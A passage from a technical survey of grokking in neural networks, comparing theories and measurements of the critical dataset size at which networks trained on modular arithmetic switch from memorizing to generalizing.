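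exp(−(a/2)·P²·log(1/ε)) = ε^(aP²/2).

The exponent that takes the place of λ is then aP²/2, so the more efficient circuit has the lower exponent. But unlike the usual λ, this exponent depends on the strength of the prior, and the calculation works only when outputs grow exactly as the square of the weights.

In the usual case, the norm enters the free energy through the constant term. The crossover is then where

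(c·n − λ_gen)·log n + (a/2)·(‖w_mem‖² − ‖w_gen‖²) = 0.

A stronger prior should move the crossover unless the two solutions have equal norms at λ_gen/c. The ungrokking threshold didn't move when Varma and colleagues changed the weight decay, which fits circuit efficiency better than it fits this equation. But the comparison is loose because their optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that this breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation of weight decay as a prior.

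### Does the norm have to fall?

Later experiments have mostly examined how the norm changes during training instead of repeating the ungrokking tests. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked it in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had memorized. The norm at memorization didn't predict how long generalization would take, but how fast the norm fell did.

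Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay. Up to a constant factor, it is

(1/γ)·log(‖w_mem‖²/‖w_gen‖²),

where γ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights. Because of the logarithm, raising the ratio of squared norms from 7.5 to 28.5, the range they measured, lengthens the delay by a factor of only about 1.7. Their 293 runs followed the predicted dependence on weight decay, learning rate and the norm ratio closely. On a different task, sparse parity, the norm ended higher than it had been at memorization, and all 15 runs generalized without delay, as the theory requires.

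But the formula fits poorly near the critical size. If the two norms become equal there, as circuit efficiency implies, the logarithm goes to zero and the delay should disappear. Instead, the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, which Varma and colleagues list as an unsolved puzzle. Shrinking the weights can't account for most of that time, and the search for a generalizing circuit is a likelier cause.

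A falling norm could also result from generalization, since a network that has learned the rule can shrink its weights without losing accuracy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this possibility and attributes generalization to the effective learning rate, the size of the training steps relative to the weights. Networks generalized quickly and reliably even when the researchers kept resetting the norm to its original value. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also controlled the norm, and attributes the delay in generalization to spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a spectrum is spread.

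These results show that the norm doesn't have to fall, but they don't rule out circuit efficiency. If two circuits have the same fixed norm, the more efficient one produces larger logits and so has a lower loss. Testing efficiency requires comparing norms at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did.

### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is its reliance on weight decay, because other researchers had already seen grokking without weight decay. They argue that the explanation is incomplete but not wrong. Gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, and the speed of the transition would then depend on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay gets weaker but still happens when weight decay is zero.

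This has some theoretical support, since gradient descent on cross-entropy favors large gaps between logits relative to the weight norm in certain networks. Such a network can become more efficient while its norm keeps growing. But Varma and colleagues didn't test the reply, and an unspecified additional pressure could explain almost any result.

How often networks generalize without weight decay depends on the setup. In the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, only the regularized networks grokked. Kaarel and Dmitry report that well-designed networks for modular addition often generalize at once without explicit regularization, and suggest that starting from small weights has a similar effect to weight decay. Part of the disagreement is over what "grokking" means. Vaintrob counts any sudden improvement on unseen inputs, even if it comes before the network has memorized its training data,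 while Kaarel uses the word only for improvement after training accuracy is perfect.

Other penalties can replace weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on 40% of the sums modulo 97, penalizing either the sum of the absolute values of the weights or the nuclear norm, which favors matrices with few independent directions. Both penalties produced grokking, and with the absolute-value penalty the ordinary weight norm rose as the networks generalized. The ordinary norm is therefore not a general measure of which solution training tends toward.

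Circuit efficiency can accommodate part of this, because the toy model also covers penalties on other powers of the weights. With the absolute-value penalty, the condition for a single winner changes from κ ≥ 2 to κ ≥ 1. Mixtures should then be rarer and the change at the critical size sharper. An ungrokking experiment could test both predictions.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, present a more direct challenge. They trained a network on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then used its output probabilities to help train a second network on addition modulo 107. With 20% of the possible sums, about 2,290 examples, ordinary training failed even after 30,000 iterations. When training also used the first network's output probabilities, the second network generalized quickly, even without weight decay and while its norm was rising. They conclude that networks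 can grok below the critical dataset size.

But 20% is well above the 6% to 8% at which the networks of Varma and colleagues ungrokked, so the rule may already have been the more efficient solution. In that case the first network only helped the second one find it sooner. The first network also supplied information that isn't in the labels, whereas the dataset size in both theories is the number of examples with labels alone. The experiment is good evidence that a threshold measured by training from scratch can reflect a failure to find the rule, but it doesn't show which solution is favored at that size. To show that, Singh and colleagues would have to remove the first network's outputs and continue training on the same labeled examples.

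Generalization can also disappear without any change in the dataset. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay stopped generalizing after very long training on their original data, and calls this "anti-grokking". The circuit efficiency theory doesn't predict this collapse, but its predictions assume weight decay or some other pressure toward efficient circuits. If gradient descent alone supplies that pressure, a network that grokked without weight decay should keep generalizing when trained further on large subsets of its data, and ungrok on small ones. Varma agreed in the AXRP interview that the theory predicts this, but didn't report testing it.

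## Dataset-size thresholds measured in training from scratch

Ungrokking experiments start from a network that has already learned the rule. Most other experiments start from random weights, train on datasets of several sizes for a fixed number of steps, and report the smallest size at which the network generalized. That size depends on the number of steps, because networks usually take longer to generalize with less data.

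### Waiting time and dataset size

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, were the first to describe the delay. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on part of the table of a binary operation and tested it on the rest. Most of the operations were modulo 97, and a standard run lasted 100,000 steps. The network generally needed a larger share of the table to generalize on more complicated operations. It never generalized on x³ + xy² + y, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

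This order fits λ_gen/c if complicated rules have a higher λ_gen. Symmetric operations are harder to interpret. The networks tended to need less data for x + y than for related operations without that symmetry. A transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs, which makes a symmetric rule simpler. But a network that ignores order has only about half as many answers to store, which should make memorizing easier and raise the dataset size at the crossover.

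Power and colleagues measured the wait before generalization on the composition of permutations of five objects, whose table has 14,400 entries, and extended the runs to 500,000 steps. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, though the networks still fitted their training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. If the wait keeps growing at that rate, a run five times as long lowers the measured threshold by only four or five percentage points, so a threshold can look settled even though longer runs would lower it further.

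Anish Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* covers many more settings but only larger datasets. Kataria chose 384 combinations of task, width, learning rate, weight decay and data share for networks with two hidden layers, and trained each for up to 150,000 steps. The tasks were addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The training sets held 30%, 50%, 70% or 97% of the pairs. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized, and in those the waiting time was roughly proportional to

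n^(−2.04) · width^(−0.27),

with further factors for the learning rate and weight decay. Doubling the data cut the wait to about a quarter, while doubling the width shortened it by a factor of only 1.2.

The exponent is much larger in magnitude near the threshold. At 27.5% of the table, the wait grows by 45% for each percentage point of data removed, which corresponds to a local exponent of about −10. Kataria's fit averages over datasets well above the threshold and leaves out the 59 runs that never generalized, so it describes the part of the range where generalization is easier. A power law also has no threshold, because it gives a finite wait for every dataset size.

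In one setting for addition modulo 113, Kataria's networks took about 5,660 steps to generalize from 30% of the pairs. Extrapolated to 904 examples, the power law gives about 108,000 steps, which is within the budget. But Varma and colleagues' transformers often needed millions of steps even with 1,500 to 2,050 examples. The architectures differ, but a gap that large suggests that the power law fails long before the crossover.

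### When more data slows training

Networks can need more updates to generalize when the dataset grows. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained transformers to produce the table of scores that biologists use to align two strings of DNA letters. With five letters per string, there are about a million possible inputs. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples, and each run lasted up to 50,000 updates. Networks reached 98% accuracy in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size and took longer with the largest dataset. Lee and No found no such slowdown for three-digit multiplication.

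The result depends on whether training time is measured in updates or in passes through the dataset. Each update used 160 examples, so a full run made 40,000 passes through the smallest dataset but only 80 through the largest. When So and colleagues counted passes, larger datasets again needed less training. Kataria used the whole training set for every step, so each step was one pass, and the two results are compatible.

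Part of the slowdown may come from the loss of accidental patterns that help training on small samples. In a study by So and colleagues, networks learned a rule that sets each cell in a row to 1 exactly when its two neighbors differ. Over all possible rows, neither neighbor alone predicts the result. In a small random sample, one neighbor predicts it slightly by chance, which gives training something to start from, but this pattern fades as the sample grows. When the researchers restored such patterns by training on rows with unusually many ones, the networks learned the rule sooner, even though the test rows were unbiased.

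None of this enters λ_gen/c. A larger dataset can increase the rule's advantage over memorization while making the rule slower to learn, so slow learning at a given size isn't evidence that the size is near n*.

### Why a fixed run overestimates the threshold

The crossover size n* doesn't depend on training time, but whether a network generalizes by the end of a run also depends on the run's length. The dataset has to be large enough to favor the rule over memorization, and the network has to learn the rule before the run ends. Just above n*, the run usually ends too soon, so the measured threshold is higher than n*.

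Suppose the true threshold n* is 900 examples, and a network trained on 3,000 examples takes 10,000 steps to generalize, with that time doubling for every 100 examples removed. A run of 40,000 steps would put the threshold at 2,800. A run of ten million steps, 250 times as long, would put it at about 2,000, still more than twice the true value.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found direct evidence that networks that generalize slowly can look like networks that fail to generalize. They rescaled the weights after every step to hold the weight norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which the same networks normally generalize. Raising that multiple by 0.1 roughly doubled the time to generalize. In short training runs, a high norm seemed to prevent generalization, but longer runs showed that it only delayed it.

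The bias can go the other way if a network learns the rule before it memorizes. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, saw this order in small transformers, which generalized without delay even when they had enough capacity to memorize the data. If such a network trained on fewer than n* examples, it might generalize early and switch to memorizing later, and a run that ended before the switch would look like a success. This is less of a concern in experiments where memorization clearly comes first.

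Ungrokking avoids the search for the rule but can produce the opposite error. If training stops before the network has had time to return to memorizing, the network still generalizes and the measured threshold is too low. This error should be smaller, since networks usually memorize much faster than they learn the rule, but nobody seems to have checked whether that holds for a network that starts from the rule.

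The two methods therefore bracket n*. For the transformers of Varma and colleagues, the lower end is the ungrokking range of 800 to 1,000 examples, and the upper end is 1,532 examples, the size at which one network trained from random weights eventually generalized fully. The bracket is loose because the threshold varies between random initializations.

### Predicted and measured sizes for p = 113

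In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They report that the networks generalized after a delay when trained on 30% to 50% of the possible input pairs, and immediately when trained on 60% or more. With 10% or 20%, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 passes through the training data.

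Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found a lower threshold. Test accuracy stayed below 50% with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. With 2,000, the network fitted its training data within the first 500 steps and reached 100% test accuracy after about 3,500. Larger datasets shortened the delay between memorization and generalization until the two happened almost together.

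Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied the transformer's width as well as the dataset size. They used seven widths from 32 to 64 and datasets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples in steps of 200, with 11 random starts for each combination. Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while those of width 32 needed 4,000.

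At each width, test accuracy was intermediate over a range of about 1,000 examples below the threshold. Huang and colleagues interpret this as semi-grokking. They show one run that behaves this way, but the accuracy curves are averages over the 11 starts. An average of 50% could also mean that half the networks had generalized and the other half had not yet.

| | Training examples | Share of all inputs | Network | Training |
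|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted n*, λ_gen = 4p | 452 | 3.5% | Idealized small network | – |
| Predicted n*, λ_gen = 8p | 904 | 7.1% | Small networks, fitted for p up to 53 | – |
| Ungrokking, Varma and colleagues | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | One-layer transformer, width 128 | Starts from the rule |
| Semi-grokking range, Varma and colleagues | 1,500–2,050 | 12–16% | Same | Millions of passes |
| Smallest that grokked, Zhu and colleagues | 2,000 | 16% | One-layer transformer, width 128 | About 3,500 steps |
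| Smallest that grokked reliably, Huang and colleagues | 3,000 | 23% | One-layer transformer, width 64 | Tens of thousands of passes |
| Same | 4,000 | 31% | One-layer transformer, width 32 | Same |
| Smallest that grokked, Nanda and colleagues | 3,831 | 30% | One-layer transformer | 40,000 passes for the sizes that failed |
| Smallest tried, Kataria | 3,831 | 30% | Two hidden layers, widths 128–512 | Up to 150,000 steps |

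Every threshold measured in training from random weights is about two to nine times the predicted value. If the measured thresholds are upper estimates, this is the expected direction, so they are consistent with the argument. But they give it little support, because almost any prediction below 1,500 examples would also be consistent with them. Evidence against the prediction would be a network that kept generalizing no matter how long it trained on far fewer than 452 examples, and none of these studies found one.

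Differences in training length also cannot fully explain why the thresholds disagree. Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that generalized from 2,000 examples in 3,500 steps, while Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on the same task that did not generalize from 2,554 examples in 40,000 steps. The waiting time must therefore depend on details that neither λ nor weight norm accounts for. Normalization layers are one candidate, because Truong and colleagues found that they change how weight norm affects the waiting time.

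Ungrokking gives the most useful comparison, but the matching prediction, 904, comes from a small network without attention and from smaller primes. Panickssery and Vaintrob stopped at p = 53 partly because their networks ended further from zero loss for primes above 50, which made the estimates noisier. They expected the linear growth to continue with more computation but did not test this.

The figure of one unit per stored example is another weak point. If the networks trained on symmetric random tables stored each mirrored pair only once, the figure becomes about 1.6 units per fact. Few pairs in a 7% sample of the inputs have their mirror image in the sample too, so nearly every example would require the full 1.6 units, and the predictions would fall from 452 and 904 to roughly 280 and 570. Counting bits instead of dimensions gave values up to 1,383. The measurement of λ therefore gives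 the right order of magnitude, but the close match at 904 is partly luck.

### Smoother transitions in text classification

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a critical size in tasks without an exact rule. They trained one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. They multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay to produce a delay between memorizing and generalizing.

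On IMDB, test accuracy rose gradually from about 67% with small training sets to about 80% with larger ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks learned something useful even well below the supposed threshold. On Yelp, cutting the data from about 352,000 reviews to a tenth of that lowered performance by only about 5%. When accuracy rises this gradually, the critical size depends on the accuracy the experimenter requires.

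Zhu and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the larger datasets and the more complicated representations that language needs. Vaintrob's picture of circuits with different efficiencies suggests a related reason. Addition is unusual because one rule covers every input, whereas sentiment depends on many partial rules, some covering thousands of reviews and others only a few. If each rule has its own crossover, the network should learn them one after another as the dataset grows, rather than in one sharp change.

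### Does the threshold grow in proportion to p?

If n* is proportional to p, a fixed share of the inputs should fall below n* for small p and above it for large p. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an experiment close to this test, with networks trained on 30% of the pairs for each of seven moduli. With p = 61 (about 1,116 training examples), the networks failed to reach near-perfect accuracy. With p = 73, 80, 96, 101, 102 and 149, they passed 99% from all three random starts.

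If the threshold were a fixed share of all possible examples, the outcome would have been the same for every modulus, so this result is evidence against a fixed share. If the threshold is a multiple of p, the change in outcome between p = 61 and p = 73 puts that multiple between about 18 and 22. For p = 113, the threshold would be about 2,070 to 2,470 examples, close to the other thresholds measured in training from random weights.

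But the experiment can't show that the growth is linear, because a constant threshold anywhere between 1,116 and 1,599 examples fits the results equally well, as does growth proportional to p^1.5. The evidence also rests on a single modulus for which the networks failed to generalize. That failure is specific to the setup, since Truong and colleagues' networks generalized for p = 59 with 30% of the pairs, or about 1,044 examples.

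*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) varied the modulus, up to 10, in two-number tasks that always used the same 100 pairs of digits. Networks began to generalize at a sharp threshold in the share of pairs used for training, and this threshold depended on the modulus. The number of possible answers therefore seems to matter even when the number of inputs is fixed. However, the moduli are too small to show whether the threshold grows in proportion to the modulus or in some other way.

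Weight norms provide a more indirect test. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, the norm at which networks generalized rose from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97, roughly as p^0.38, so the squared norm grew roughly as p^0.76. If storing an example adds a fixed amount to the squared norm whatever the modulus, the crossover in the weight-size version of the argument should also grow as p^0.76, slightly slower than linearly. At p = 59, the norm changed by only 1–2% as the training share went from 30% to 65%, which supports the premise that the rule's complexity does not depend on n. However, these norms were measured when test accuracy passed 90%, while the weights were still shrinking, so the finished rule may have a different norm.

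Song and Ye's results at large p are also compatible with a threshold that grows more slowly than p². They trained transformers on half of the pairs for division modulo p. For p = 197 and 199, no width produced a delay in all ten random starts. If the threshold is proportional to p, half of the pairs exceeds it by a larger factor as p grows, and a large surplus of data usually shortens the delay. Song and Ye have another explanation that doesn't require a critical size. They propose that a larger dataset takes longer to memorize, so memorization no longer happens well before generalization.

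Repeating the ungrokking experiment at several moduli would test the two hypotheses directly. If we take 900 examples as the threshold for p = 113, they predict clearly different results.

| p | Threshold if proportional to p | Threshold if a fixed share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 470 | 245 |
| 113 | 900 | 900 |
| 227 | 1,808 | 3,632 |

Nobody appears to have done this. Even proportional growth would not distinguish the λ argument from theories, such as Tian's, that can produce a threshold without comparing complexities.

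### Does the threshold depend on width?

We can answer this with the formula λ_gen/c only if we know how λ_gen and c change with the network's width. The two available measurements of λ_gen conflict, and nobody has measured c at different widths, so there are two natural cases to consider for each.

| Dependence of λ_gen on width | n* when width doubles, if c is constant | n* when width doubles, if c is proportional to width |
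|---|---|---|
| Almost none (Panickssery and Vaintrob) | About the same | About half |
| Proportional (Cullen and colleagues) | Doubles | The same |

Huang and colleagues found that n* fell by 25% when the width doubled from 32 to 64. None of the four cases matches this exactly, and the case in which n* doubles changes it in the wrong direction. Cullen and colleagues' formulas imply this doubling of n* when there are fewer examples than hidden neurons. When there are more examples, both of their coefficients are proportional to width, and λ no longer determines a critical size.

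If λ_gen is constant, the amount each stored example adds to the memorizing solution's learning coefficient would have to rise by a third when the width doubles to produce the 25% fall. That is possible, since a wider network has more ways to store an example and training may not lead to the one that adds the least. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that, in terms of weight norm, memorizing becomes less efficient relative to the rule as networks get wider. They inferred this from test accuracy and did not measure the efficiency of either circuit.

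The trend roughly agrees with results from the other transformers. If the threshold fell another 25% from width 64 to width 128, it would be 2,250 examples. Zhu and colleagues found a threshold between 1,500 and 2,000 at width 128.

A simpler explanation is that wide networks generalize sooner, so more of them succeed before the run ends even though n* doesn't change. Kataria's exponents allow a rough check. If the time to generalize is proportional to n^(−2.04) · width^(−0.27), a network twice as wide can generalize in the same time with about 9% less data. The saving would be even smaller near the threshold, where the time depends more steeply on n. Speed alone therefore seems to explain less than half of the 25%, although the exponents come from networks of widths 128 to 512, and width may matter more in narrower ones.

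On IMDB, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger networks needing more data to reach the same accuracy across widths from 16 to 256. A λ_gen proportional to width predicts a trend in this direction. But the result may come from the method used to induce the delay, which was to multiply all the starting weights by ten. This gives wider networks a larger total norm to reduce under the same weak weight decay, so they may have been further from convergence.

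Very narrow networks can't store the whole training set. With 3,000 examples, some of Huang and colleagues' networks of width 8 first memorized part of the data, then improved on the training and test pairs together. At this width, memorization fits the training data less well than the rule does, so the loss term in the free energy is enough on its own to favor the rule, without a difference in λ. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on unseen pairs rose with width, dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, and rose again in wider networks. The drop begins at the width where networks can memorize the whole training set but 2,600 examples are still too few to favor the rule.

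Making the rule harder widened this gap, as expected from a larger λ_gen. When Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 examples, accuracy on unseen pairs fell to zero at width 24, which had not happened with a + b. Both tasks are symmetric, so the number of different answers to memorize was about the same.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the formula. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random. A network has to memorize the random answers whether or not it learns to add. If complexities simply add up, those answers contribute equally to both solutions, so their contribution cancels and n* stays the same. But networks generalized on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than the ones that sufficed for addition alone. The amount of random data had little effect on that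 size. In smaller networks, the memorized answers and the addition rule must interfere with each other, either because they share the same weights or because the random answers make the rule harder to find during training. Giving the two tasks separate parts of the feed-forward layer reduced the size needed, which suggests that shared weights are at least part of the cause.

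## Other reasons why too little data prevents generalization

A small dataset can prevent a network from generalizing even when memorization is no simpler than the rule. The examples may fit more than one rule, or they may be too few to make the useful features stable. The network may still depend on the random features it started with. Training may also fail to reach the solution the posterior favors.

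### Too few examples to determine the rule

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) defines the critical size as the size of the smallest training set that determines how a network must arrange the numbers internally. The paper works this out for addition, without wraparound, of two numbers between 0 and p − 1. The network assigns each number a trainable vector, adds the two vectors and passes the sum to a decoder network, which outputs the answer.

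E₅ denotes the vector for the number 5, and likewise for other numbers. If the decoder has learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, and E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, then it receives the same input for 5 + 9 and gets it right without training on it. If both sums are in the training set, and the decoder gives different answers for different vector sums, then fitting the data requires E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. With enough equations of this kind, the vectors must lie at equal steps along a line, and the network generalizes. With too few, many other arrangements fit the training data equally well.

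For p = 10 there are 55 possible examples, counting 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as one. The threshold is near 40% of them, or 22 examples, both in theory and in the trained networks. Counting equations gives the same number. Placing ten vectors at equal steps along a line takes eight equations, because the starting point and the step are free. A group of k training examples with the same answer gives k − 1 equations, so the total is the number of examples minus the number of different answers. A random set of 22 examples has 13.7 different answers on average, which leaves 8.3 equations. For large p, the same count gives a threshold of about 2.2p, or roughly 250 examples for p = 113.

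This threshold is proportional to p, like the complexity crossover, but it doesn't carry over directly to modular addition. With wraparound, the full set of equations would make all the vectors identical, so the decoder has to give some different totals the same answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for how the decoder groups totals.

The theory also explains why networks take longer to generalize near the threshold. It treats the vectors as sliding downhill toward an arrangement that satisfies the equations, and the slowest part of this motion determines how long generalization takes. The speed of that slowest part is usually zero below the threshold and rises with the amount of data above it. In training, networks also generalized sooner as the amount of data increased above the threshold.

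A network can fail to learn the rule even when it has enough data to determine it. Liu and colleagues also trained on 45 of the 55 sums, about twice the threshold, while varying the learning rates and the weight decay. Depending on the settings, networks generalized immediately, generalized late or did not generalize. They memorized when the decoder learned quickly and the vectors moved slowly.

Ungrokking is hard to explain this way, because a network that has learned the rule has already arranged its vectors correctly. If we remove examples, the vectors still satisfy the remaining equations, so the theory gives no reason for them to move. A direct test would compare training sets of the same size that supply different numbers of equations. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts different outcomes for these sets, while the prediction based on λ_gen/c depends only on their size.

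### Numbers missing from the sample

An even simpler requirement is that every number appears as an answer in the training set, because a network can't learn to output an answer that never occurs. Among n random examples, about p·e^(−n/p) of the p answers are missing, and this count falls to one at n = p·log p. For p = 113 that is 534 examples, between the two crossover predictions of 452 and 904.

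| p | Examples to cover the answers (p·log p) | 4p | 8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 210 | 212 | 424 |
| 113 | 534 | 452 | 904 |
| 401 | 2,404 | 1,604 | 3,208 |
| 3,001 | 24,028 | 12,004 | 24,008 |

Covering every answer takes more than 4p examples once p exceeds 55, but more than 8p only once log p exceeds 8, near p = 3,000. So for the primes used in most experiments, a network with enough data to pass a crossover at 8p has already seen nearly every answer.

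Gaps in coverage also affect too few sums to explain the measured thresholds. The smallest subset in the appendix to the ungrokking experiment had 390 examples. A random sample of that size lacks, on average, about 3.6 of the 113 answers, about as many values of the first input, and about as many of the second. Together, these gaps affect about 9% of all sums, so they could not cause accuracy to collapse to nearly zero.

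An experimenter could remove the problem by starting every training set with the 113 doubles (0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on). The doubles contain every number in both positions and, because 113 is odd, every answer exactly once. Adding random examples then enlarges the dataset without changing its coverage, so any remaining threshold must have another cause.

### Features that are stable only with enough data

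In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian derives a threshold from how individual neurons learn. The network has one hidden layer and trains with squared error. At first, the output layer fits the training answers using the hidden layer's random features, which barely change. Weight decay keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error sends the hidden layer a signal about the answers. While the features are still close to random, each neuron responds to this signal independently of the others.

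Tian proves that in this stage each neuron moves uphill on an *energy function*. To compute it, take the neuron's activation on every training example and subtract the average. Then add up the results separately for each answer:

E(w) = ½ · the sum, over all answers, of (total centered activation on examples with that answer)².

Suppose there are four examples, two with answer A and two with answer B. A neuron with activation 4 on both A examples and 0 on both B examples has centered totals of 4 and −4, so its energy is 16. A neuron with activation 4 on one A example and one B example, and 0 on the other two, has centered totals of 0, so its energy is 0. High energy means the neuron's activation helps distinguish the two answers.

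If the training set contains every pair and p is odd, each local maximum of the energy for modular addition is a single-frequency wave. The clock algorithm needs these waves as features. Tian calculates that 2p − 2 neurons are enough to build the whole rule from them if the weights can be complex-valued. For p = 113, that is 224 neurons, compared with 12,769 if each pair were stored in its own neuron.

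Training on only a sample of the pairs changes the shape of the energy function. Tian proves that the wave maxima remain with high probability if the number of random examples is at least a constant times p·log p. With too little data, maxima that correspond to memorization can replace them. In an extreme case, where every example has the same answer and the network squares its hidden values, the best neuron responds only to the most frequent pair.

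The theorem does not give a value for the constant, so it predicts how the threshold grows but not its size. It also shows only that a certain number of examples is enough, not that smaller datasets must fail. If the constant were 1, that number would equal the coverage count, which is 534 for p = 113.

Tian tested the growth by training networks with 2,048 hidden neurons from 20 random starts per setting. The share of pairs needed for generalization fell as p increased, closely following (log p)/p. The same held for composite moduli and for groups built by combining smaller ones. This is better evidence against a fixed share than the single failure at p = 61 described earlier. But it doesn't settle whether the threshold grows as p·log p or as p. From p = 23 to p = 127, p·log p grows 8.5-fold and p grows 5.5-fold, and a constant that depends on the training settings could hide part of that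 difference.

Near the boundary, waves and memorizing features can both be maxima, and the learning rate can determine which one training reaches. With p = 127, Tian trained on 3,225 examples, 20% of the pairs, using the Adam optimizer. Learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to waves with low energy, while a rate of 0.005 led to features that had much higher energy and didn't generalize. According to Tian, small steps keep a neuron near a wave, while large steps carry it to a higher maximum.

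According to the complexity argument, the crossover for p = 127 is at 508 or 1,016 examples, so 3,225 examples should strongly favor the rule. Tian instead expects that when data are scarce and training lasts long enough, the weights will move from the waves to the memorizing features, because those have higher energy.

An experimenter could test the two predictions by taking the networks that generalized at the lower learning rates and training them further on the same examples at 0.005. They should keep the rule if the complexity argument is right, but they could lose it in Tian's account. The transformers in the ungrokking experiment kept about 70% accuracy with 6% to 8% of the pairs, which suggests that these networks would keep the rule at 20%. But those transformers had a different architecture and loss.

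The maxima of the energy function depend on which pairs the training set contains, so an evenly balanced sample might preserve the waves with fewer examples than a random one. A researcher could test this by computing the energy function directly, without training a network.

### Early training with fixed features

A network that fails to generalize may have learned features that memorize, or it may never have moved far from its initial random features. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the second case. Early in gradient descent, the network is in the *kernel regime*, where its weights change so little that it behaves like a model that only learns how to combine fixed features.

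Their argument relies on a symmetry. Before training, the network has no information about how the numbers are related, so if we relabeled the inputs and answers at random, the scrambled table would be just as easy to learn as the original. A fixed-feature model would therefore have to do equally well on every scrambled table. But with n examples, its predictions can vary in only a limited number of directions, too few to approximate all those tables.

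Mohamadi and colleagues prove that there is a constant C such that, with fewer than C·p² examples, the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. A network in the kernel regime therefore needs at least a fixed share of all pairs, however large p is. They don't give a value for C, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the minimum number of examples for p = 113. It also applies only to squared error, and a network with a large squared error can still choose the right answer every time. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but leave the proof to future work.

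Networks that have left the kernel regime need far less data. If no single weight is too large and the correct answer scores higher than the others by a wide enough margin, on the order of p^(5/3) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and the unknown constant, that is 2,641 examples for p = 113, or 21% of the pairs. This share falls as p grows.

In a second version of the task, the network receives a, b and a proposed answer c, and has to indicate whether c is correct. On the order of p² of the p³ possible triples are sufficient, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One ordinary example contains as much information as p triples, because it settles all p possible answers for its pair. The bound therefore corresponds to a number of pairs roughly proportional to p, the same growth as in the complexity argument. The two versions use different losses and proofs,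 so the gap between p^(5/3) and p may come from the method of proof.

The experiments covered six primes between 113 and 613, with up to 2p^(5/3) examples for each. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the results support the p^(5/3) bound. But the bound is only an upper limit on the number of examples needed, which could grow more slowly, as p or p·log p.

They also found that the network's effective features barely changed until it had fitted its training data, and changed substantially only afterward. A one-layer transformer showed the same pattern, although the theory doesn't cover its optimizer. Smaller starting weights made the network leave the kernel regime sooner and could remove the gap between training and test accuracy, but slowed learning overall.

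This is good evidence about why networks fail to generalize early in training, but it doesn't explain why they would still fail after very long training. It also doesn't explain ungrokking, because a network that starts from the rule already has useful features and no longer treats all scrambled tables alike. We can test whether this mechanism causes a particular failure by checking how much the network's features have changed during training. If they are still close to their random starting values, the network never left the kernel regime, but if they have changed a lot and the network still memorizes, something else is causing the failure.

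We can distinguish some of these explanations by how the threshold grows with p. The table below extends the earlier comparison between proportional growth and a fixed share, again taking 900 examples as the threshold at p = 113.

| Growth of the threshold | Where it comes from | p = 59 | p = 227 | p = 1,009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Complexity crossover; count of equations | 470 | 1,808 | 8,000 |
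| p·log p | Coverage; Tian's stable features | 405 | 2,075 | 11,800 |
| p^(5/3) | Sufficient amount after the kernel regime | 305 | 2,878 | 34,600 |
| p² | Kernel regime | 245 | 3,632 | 71,800 |

The first two rows differ by only about 15% at p = 227, which is probably less than the variation between random starts. Distinguishing them would take primes near 1,000 or above, and even those would not distinguish the complexity crossover from the count of equations.

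### A favored solution that training does not reach

Even when the rule is learnable from the dataset and favored, a network may also fail to generalize because training doesn't reach the solution that uses it.

The memorizing and generalizing solutions are like two valleys with a ridge between them. If the memorizing valley's free energy is 5 units higher, measured in units of the noise in training, then at equilibrium the network is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be in the generalizing valley. The time it takes to get there grows exponentially with the height of the ridge.

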